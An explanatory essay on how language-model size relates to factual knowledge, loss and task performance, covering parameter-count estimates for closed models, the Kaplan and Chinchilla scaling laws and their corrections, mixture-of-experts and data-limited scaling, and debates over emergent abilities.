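Part of this fit comes from the way Li chose the questions. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, and then took equal numbers from tiers defined by model size. Scores on such a test are bound to rise with size among the reference models. Most of the other models, from 19 developers, fall near the same line, so the relationship isn't only an artefact of this selection. Still, the test is better evidence of how big a model is than of how strongly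 knowledge depends on size in general.

The line is also least certain for the largest models, where accuracy matters most. Only two calibration points lie above 1 trillion parameters, and one version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the largest model in the set, was estimated at about a tenth of its true size. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, whose makers have since disclosed sizes of 2.8 and 2.4 trillion parameters, would be good tests of whether the line holds at larger sizes.

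### The dispute over the first version

The paper's first version, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. It used 89 models, a different scoring rule and a different formula, N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147), where A is the score and N is the number of parameters in billions. Under that formula, a score of 0.573 corresponded to 1 trillion parameters and 0.72 to 10 trillion. The paper's abstract still includes results from that version.

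The first version deducted a point for every wrong answer but nothing for a refusal to answer, so a model that guessed wildly could score below zero on the hard tiers. The paper's text said that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line relating score to parameter count. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to many more parameters, so the estimates for the best closed models rose sharply.

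Two outside researchers found the mismatch when they reran the analysis in May. They also flagged 131 of the questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong, many because two or more researchers shared the name in the question. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They gave this figure to show how easily the estimate changes, not as the model's true size.

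Li agreed with much of this in a public reply, conceding that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that giving a single number had been a mistake. The revised paper removes the penalty, so scores can no longer be negative, and corrects or replaces many of the questions. It also gives results for GPT-5.5 under other scoring rules.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Fit to known models (R²) | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
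|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 0.91 | 4.7 trillion |
| Half a point | Raised to zero | 0.94 | 4.6 trillion |
| Half a point | Kept | 0.91 | 2.2 trillion |
| One point | Raised to zero | 0.93 | 4.9 trillion |
| One point | Kept | 0.83 | 1.5 trillion |
| Two points | Raised to zero | 0.92 | 4.4 trillion |
| Two points | Kept | 0.72 | 0.97 trillion |

The fourth row uses the original code's scoring rule but gives 4.9 trillion parameters, compared with 9.7 trillion in the first version. The corrected questions and other revisions alone therefore cut the original estimate by about half. The first and third rows fit the known models equally well, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of two, so a good fit to open models doesn't show which scoring rule is right for closed ones.

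Li chose not to penalize wrong answers, because a penalty could be adjusted until the results looked right. This is sensible, but it can lower the size estimates for models that often decline to answer when unsure. Claude Opus 4.7 comes out at 538 billion parameters with no penalty and 1.5 trillion with a penalty of two points. Claude Sonnet 4 is an even odder case, scoring 51.1% where its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. Under the formula, those scores would mean that Anthropic had cut the model from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. The newer model refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, against 15% for the older one, so more frequent refusals probably explain most of the difference.

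### What survived the dispute

Two of Li's findings are more reliable than the estimates for individual models, because they rest on open models whose sizes are known. The first is that the total parameter counts of mixture-of-experts models predicted their factual knowledge better than their active counts did, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.51 in the first version and 0.67 against 0.41 in the revision. These figures exaggerate the difference, because most of the active counts were between 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation for a regression to use. When the first version predicted model size, the typical error was a factor of 1.69 with active counts, only slightly worse than the 1.49 with total counts. Still, it makes sense that total counts predict better, since idle experts store facts too.

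The second finding is that open models of a given size have not become better at recalling rare facts since 2023. Li added release dates to the regression for 96 models released between September 2023 and April 2026. In the first version, scores at a fixed size changed by −0.1 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.08. The revised figure is +0.09. Even if that gain is real, a year of it would raise scores no more than making the model about 17% larger. The outside researchers tested this result by allowing for differences between developers and model families, among other changes, and it held.

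Model size explained about half of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test made up of graduate-level science questions (R² of 0.52), compared with 90% on Li's test for the same 30 models. Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month, or 24 a year. Letting a model reason before answering added only about two points to its score on Li's test. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact that it partly remembers, but it cannot supply one that the model never stored, such as the year a town was founded.

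Extra parameters most clearly give a model room for facts that appear rarely in the training text. This is a slightly awkward success for the scaling hypothesis. Branwen expected large networks to become intelligent because general methods would eventually be more efficient than memorising, but memorising is the ability that follows size most closely here. Developers have meanwhile found ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters. A larger model trained with these newer methods might reason better still, but comparing different companies' models can't test this.

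A model's factual knowledge depends on its training data as well as its size. The first version estimated Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B at about 3.5 to 4.2 times their true size, possibly because their unusually large training sets gave them more knowledge than is typical for their size. A fact has to appear in the training data often enough for a model to learn it, and spare parameters don't help with facts that never appear there.

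### What remains unknown about the newest models

The two methods give conflicting estimates of GPT-4o's size. Erdil's reasoning implies that it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. In Li's first version, the two models showed almost exactly the same amount of factual knowledge, which translated into 720 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 666 billion for GPT-4. The margins of error overlap, but an eightfold reduction in size should have removed a lot of rare knowledge. Perhaps OpenAI shrank the model less than its price suggested. Or GPT-4 may have had capacity for many more facts than it learned in training, so a smaller, better-trained model could match it. GPT-4's size is also unconfirmed.

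The estimates for the GPT-5 series show how difficult it is to determine a single model's size with this method. In the first version, the estimates fell from 4.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5 to 1.0 trillion for GPT-5.4. Li suggested, plausibly, that these releases were all of similar size but trained on different data. But if different data can change an estimate fourfold, it could also explain much of the jump to GPT-5.5, which Li interpreted as a real increase in size.

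For closed models, the evidence supports little more than rough estimates of size. GPT-5.5 probably has over a trillion parameters, but it could be larger or smaller than Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters fall well inside the interval estimated for GPT-5.5. The same is true of Claude Fable 5, which Li puts at 3.5 trillion with no penalty and 5.8 trillion with the heaviest one. These estimates are currently too imprecise to show whether the best closed models are ahead of the open ones because they are bigger.

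Undisclosed model sizes make a recent trend in OpenAI's pretraining losses hard to explain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Larger models could explain the change. But OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more code of a similar kind could account for some of the fall, as could better training methods. To separate these causes, outsiders would need at least the parameter count and the amount of training data for each of the 13 models.

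## Controlled experiments on model size and prediction error

Released models differ in too many other ways to show what size contributes. Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by training a model family, a set of models of many sizes trained on the same text with the same or nearly the same recipe, and comparing the models' losses. If the loss falls steadily from the smallest model to the largest, size is the obvious cause. Model families are also less prone to selection bias, because researchers usually report the mediocre models along with the good ones.

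One weakness of this design is that the same training recipe may not suit every model size. Settings that work well for a large model can make a small one perform worse than it otherwise would, so the measured difference between them reflects the settings as well as size. This happened in the study that made scaling laws famous, and other researchers worked out how four years later.

### Kaplan's law

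Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings. Their text came from web pages linked on Reddit and ran to about 23 billion tokens. The standard run had 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so a model went through the text roughly six times. Models above a billion parameters needed a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) to fit in memory, but otherwise the recipe hardly varied. The losses lay close to a simple curve:

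L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss in nats and N is the number of parameters. This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor shrinks the loss by the same proportion whatever the starting value of N. Doubling N cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

For a model of GPT-1's size, 117 million parameters, the law gives a loss of 2.80 nats. For one of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, it gives 1.60, which is 43% lower. The formula strictly requires parameter counts that exclude embeddings, but using those counts changes the percentage by only about one point. A bigger worry is that GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters as any model in the study.

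The 43% also assumes that data is not the limit. To cover cases where it is, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula, with D for the number of tokens in the dataset:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

If both models had only 22 billion tokens to learn from, the same growth in size would lower the loss by 27%, from 2.74 to 2.01. More than a third of the benefit disappears because the larger model has too little text.

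A transformer's shape made little difference to its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which is good evidence that a single number can describe the size of a transformer. That number isn't enough to compare different kinds of network, because LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers of the same size on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

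Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a training compute budget, C, between model size and data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers mostly favored size over data even more than this. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion.

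### Chinchilla's law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, a middle-sized model had the lowest loss, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest used up the budget before they had seen enough text. These two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for how the best model size grows with compute, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

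If compute grows a thousandfold, the best model becomes about 155 times larger under Kaplan's exponent and 32 times larger under an exponent of 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model size that each law predicted to be best at 10²¹ operations. The 2.8-billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model based on Kaplan's law.

For their remaining method they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

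L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from training on too few tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

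| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The data term is larger for both models, but for Gopher it is nearly five times as large as the size term. Doubling Gopher's parameters would lower its predicted loss by 0.01 nats, while doubling its training text would lower it by 0.04. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would do no better than Chinchilla. Megatron-Turing NLG, which has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on slightly less data, has a predicted loss about 0.01 nats lower.

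Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and beat it on most benchmarks. But the comparison isn't fully controlled. Chinchilla used a better optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and these changes alone clearly lowered the loss in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test text. The 400 smaller models are therefore stronger evidence for the law than the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher.

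### Errors in the Chinchilla constants

The published formula had a puzzling feature. It implied that the best model of Chinchilla's size would train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, and fitted the formula again:

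L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to establish.

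The constants matter because they determine which model has the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Loss is lowest when the size term multiplied by its exponent equals the data term multiplied by its exponent. If the exponents are nearly equal, limited size and limited training text add about the same amount to the best model's loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that near-equal exponents also keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant at every scale. With the new constants, each limit adds about 0.08 nats to Chinchilla's loss, so it was close to the best model for its compute. For Gopher, limited size adds 0.05 nats and limited data adds 0.13.

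The new fit also halves Chinchilla's predicted lead, putting Gopher's loss at 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.97. The claim about the infinitely large model no longer holds, because a model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla if it had about 2 trillion parameters. That would be a very inefficient use of compute, but it means size can make up for missing data more than the original constants suggested.

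The correction did not change the main conclusion. The corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, in line with the other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a more exact reading of the same figure, with an exponent of about 0.50 and a margin of error over forty times wider than the published one.

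### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup, then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decline over 131 billion tokens for every model, and many of the losses they compared came from much earlier in the run, when the rate was still high.

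This turned out to be a minor factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's method and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs and two collections of web text. Their initial exponent was near 0.88, Kaplan's value before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

| Method, with each correction added in turn | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
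|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without any decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates a large model's compute by about 10% but the smallest models' by about 90%. The learning-rate warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, and some small models should ideally have finished training before it ended. Kaplan's batch size was also too large for small models, leaving them only a few hundred training steps at low compute.

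Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by calculation. They took Chinchilla's law as true, removed embeddings from the parameter counts, restricted the models to Kaplan's range of sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out embeddings. Leaving out embeddings had given Kaplan and colleagues a cleaner curve of loss against size, but it led them to the wrong conclusion about how to split compute.

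Both explanations trace the error to the small models, where the method of counting parameters changes the result and a fixed training recipe distorts it most. Neither explanation casts doubt on the finding that larger models have lower loss. But a mistake in measuring small models led several companies to build models that were too large for their compute, which is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating any such curve over several orders of magnitude.

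### Which parameters count in mixture-of-experts models

Experiments on mixture-of-experts models can separate the effects of total parameters and compute per token, which always go together in dense models.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied sparsity, the share of experts that stay idle for each token. At every compute budget they tried, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best of them had more parameters in total and fewer active ones, which left enough compute to train on more text. Abnar and colleagues proposed adding sparsity, S, to the Chinchilla formula:

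L = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is now the total parameter count, and 1 − S is roughly the share of parameters in use. The third term is the loss added by using few parameters per token, and the fourth lets that added loss depend on model size. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a formula of this kind, fitted to smaller models, predicted the losses of the largest ones to within half a percent. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* reports that Moonshot also saw gains from higher sparsity at a fixed number of active parameters when it designed Kimi K2.

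Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, seem to contradict this, since they found that lower sparsity is better. The results differ because Abnar and colleagues fixed the compute, so a sparser model could be larger or train for longer, while Liew and colleagues fixed the total size and the number of tokens, so a sparser model used less compute. In Liew and colleagues' experiments, doubling the total size at constant sparsity lowered the loss by about 3.5%, and doubling the ratio of total to active experts at constant size raised it by a little over 1%.

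Total parameters predicted loss much better than active ones did, with an R² of 0.93 against 0.64. Li found that total parameters were also the better predictor of factual knowledge. But neither count equals the size of a dense model with the same performance. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models to find out how much compute a mixture-of-experts design saves. They then tested their law on a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. After a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, using about a seventh of the compute. Its dense equivalent was therefore about a third of its total parameter count and seven times its active count.

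The conversion rate isn't constant either. Tian and colleagues found that the saving grew with the compute budget, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had cited earlier evidence that it shrank as models got larger. That earlier work kept the number of training tokens fixed, which probably held back the larger models. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) reports over 280 experiments on dense and sparse models and concludes that a mixture-of-experts model can make better use of limited memory than a dense one, although it has to store its idle experts. All these studies used models with at most 28 billion total parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's size.

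### When text runs out

Chinchilla's law assumes that every training token is new. A dense model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens by its ratio, and developers already repeat some of their best text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, simulated a severe data shortage by using only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, larger models eventually got worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million because it had begun to overfit, or memorise the training text.

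Increasing model size began to lower the loss again once Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a setting that continually pulls parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual value. The loss then followed a smooth curve, 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, but the curve flattens early. By the formula, a 600-million-parameter model has a loss of about 3.51, and an infinitely large one would lower that by only another 0.08 nats. Kim and colleagues also trained three separate models of 300 million parameters each and averaged their predictions, which gave a loss below 3.43, the formula's limit for a single model of any size.

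Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition to Chinchilla's law. In its simplest version the penalty is P × R × N / U, where R is the number of extra passes through the text, N the model size, U the number of different tokens and P a fitted constant. Each repeat therefore adds more to a larger model's predicted loss, but a larger model also makes fewer passes with the same compute. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Chinchilla's law predicted the lowest loss for a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, while the new law predicted it for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was 2.88 nats, compared with 3.02 for the smaller one.

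Mixture-of-experts models tolerate repeated training text less well than dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating text about eight times did little harm to small dense models, while sparse models with the same number of active parameters were harmed from four repeats. At 32 repeats the dense models had overtaken the sparse ones. The harm increased with total parameters, presumably because inactive parameters can still store memorised text. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, put the sparse models ahead again even at 64 repeats, but no remedy made repeated text as good as new text.

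### Training past the compute-optimal point

Developers often deliberately exceed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter to save on running costs, a practice that *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) calls overtraining. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 890, according to the totals in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). That paper mislabels these figures as multiples of the Chinchilla ratio, but the correct multiples are about 14 and 44. It also gives a newer reason for overtraining, which is that a small model can make more attempts at each question with the same amount of compute.

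The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama 3. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 33 billion parameters and 660 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would need four times as much arithmetic for every token it produced. Counting both training and use, the smaller model takes less compute once it has processed about 12 trillion tokens for users. These numbers are approximate because 15 trillion training tokens is thirty times as many as in any run used to fit the formula.

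The two models in this example have the same loss, although the 33-billion-parameter model is four times the size of the other and used much less training compute. Neither parameter count nor training compute alone would have predicted this result. One can infer little about loss from a parameter count without also knowing the number of training tokens, how many of them were new, and how much of the network processes each token.

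### How far the curves reach

Within a model family, and with enough text, the claim that loss falls predictably with size has held up very well. Different teams have confirmed it with different data and architectures, and the main dispute was about how to allocate compute, not whether larger models predict better. The formulas are less reliable outside the conditions that produced them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests laws fitted to models with a single ratio of tokens to parameters on other ratios, and reports an average R² of 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. The best formula is also still in question. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both, and on one set of training runs its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's.

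Returns diminish quickly on any of these curves. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor, the lowest possible loss, takes about 49 times the compute, or roughly seven times the parameters and seven times the text. The remaining room for improvement depends on the floor, which nobody has measured directly. It is estimated from the fit, and the reanalysis raised it from 1.69 to 1.82 nats using data from the same experiments. Chinchilla's loss was therefore 0.25 nats above the floor under the original fit and 0.16 under the reanalysis. Branwen expected common sense and reasoning to come from the last small improvements in prediction, and the original estimate of how much improvement remains is more than 50% larger than the revised one.

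## Controlled experiments on model size and task performance

The loss formulas don't show whether a lower loss brings abilities people want, such as answering questions correctly or doing arithmetic. Researchers can check this directly by giving every model in a family the same tasks and comparing the scores.

### The eight sizes of GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. In their main tests, the prompt contained solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new question, a method known as few-shot prompting. The table gives the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly.

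| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 | near 0 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 50 |
| SAT analogies | 30.5 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 65.2 | 20 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 | near 0 |
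| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 | near 0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 | near 0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, round 1) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 | 33 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | near 0 |

Scores on general knowledge and pronoun resolution improve with each increase in model size in the table, but addition improves more abruptly. Models of up to 6.7 billion parameters get at most 12% of two-digit sums right, while a model twice that size gets 55.5% right. Accuracy on three-digit sums rises from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit sums in their test and found only 17 of them. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, so it was apparently calculating answers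 rather than recalling them.

The jump in size to the largest model makes progress look more sudden than it was. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, while every other step between neighbouring sizes is less than threefold. If performance on a task improved by the same amount with each doubling of parameters, the biggest gain would therefore appear at the last step.

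Performance on some tasks barely improved with model size. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the 175-billion-parameter model scored 49.4%, no better than chance. No model could restore reversed words. Models read whole tokens, which makes spelling harder, but this can't fully explain the failure because larger models did much better at removing stray symbols from words, which poses the same difficulty.

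### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As model size increases, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest in each family did much better.

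The Word in Context task is perhaps the best evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, because a larger model improved performance on a problem that had seemed to need a new idea. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had failed at the task because of its architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of network. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design, and its score rose clearly above chance when the model grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

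The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for the MMLU benchmark at 280 billion parameters for Gopher, 175 billion for GPT-3 and 70 billion for Chinchilla, which trained on more text. They also count as abilities some prompting and training techniques that help only above a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers only at around 100 billion parameters or more. Training on written instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but another team soon got it to work in smaller models with a different architecture. A threshold can therefore mean only that nobody has yet found the right method for small models.

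### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a task needs a ten-token answer and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
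|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a ten-token answer is marked correct only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, a model's score jumps from about 11% to 60% as its per-token accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95%. While per-token accuracy is below 50%, improvement does not show in the score unless the test has thousands of questions.

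Since loss is the negative logarithm of p, raising p from 80% to 95% lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.05 nats. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to ordinary text, the same proportional fall would require a model roughly 250 million times larger. The loss on sums must therefore fall much faster than the average loss, so a scaling law for the average is of little use in predicting when a model will learn to add.

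To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by counting how many symbols would have to change to make each answer correct. The sudden jumps became steady improvement. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original marking. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave marks only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave full marks if the option the model rated most likely was right and none otherwise. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown on some tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks using the probability each model gave to the right option.

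The arithmetic test omits the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the size at which two-digit addition suddenly improved, because it was not among the four sizes OpenAI then offered to outsiders. All-or-nothing marking doesn't fully explain that improvement. Even if every sum had a three-digit answer and the model got each digit right or wrong independently of the others, per-digit accuracy would have had to rise from 49% to 82% when model size doubled.

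A nearly correct sum is of little use to someone who needs the correct one. For that person, the ability does appear late and suddenly as models grow, however accuracy on individual digits changes. Schaeffer and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that nobody could have predicted it.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved in small models while the usual scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an option.

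*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests that point on two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using versions of models saved during training. It measures the probability assigned to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so a model scores better for leaning toward the right answer. Both measures stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then improved, as accuracy did. This contradicts the idea that smooth scoring always gives smooth curves. It supports the claim that ability follows loss, but increasing model size is only one way to lower the loss.

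Chance may explain many of the remaining jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each model size they trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that handled the 40-digit sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually.

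Suppose that 20% of training runs learn a skill at one model size and 80% do at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see the smaller fail and the larger succeed 64% of the time, and will probably report an emergent ability. In 32% of cases both models will fail or both will succeed, and in the other 4% only the smaller will succeed. Nearly all published scaling curves have a single run at each size, so readers can't tell from them whether a jump in performance reflects a real threshold or chance.

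Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real language models. Retraining the models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then trained 80 copies of each on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The copies with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or more. The smaller model did too once MMLU questions made up over 20% of the mixture, so extra MMLU data could replace extra size. The split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring method can't be its only cause.

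Their addition experiments did show one real threshold. Single-layer models, however wide, were perfect on sums of the length they had trained on but never solved the longer ones. With the width fixed, some runs succeeded with three layers and none with fewer, but most runs succeeded only in considerably deeper models. A single run at each size would therefore have overestimated the minimum.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Part of its evidence concerns jumps during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, finds that several statistics of a model's output change abruptly at the same point in training, while the loss curve shows nothing unusual. This is good evidence that networks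 can learn suddenly, but not that making them larger triggers sudden learning.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The most direct challenge to the claim that ability improves as loss falls is inverse scaling, in which a task score falls as models grow. An early example was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists it among several tests on which larger models gave more false or biased answers. This can happen because a model that predicts human writing better will also predict human errors better. However, TruthfulQA's questions were selected to include ones that GPT-3 got wrong, which partly explains GPT-3's poor score. Gopher's score jumped to more than 20 points above chance when the model reached 280 billion parameters.

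McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models perform worse, with a top prize of $100,000. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 of the smallest prizes, $5,000 each. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some the contestants could not use, so that the results would not depend on one model family. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

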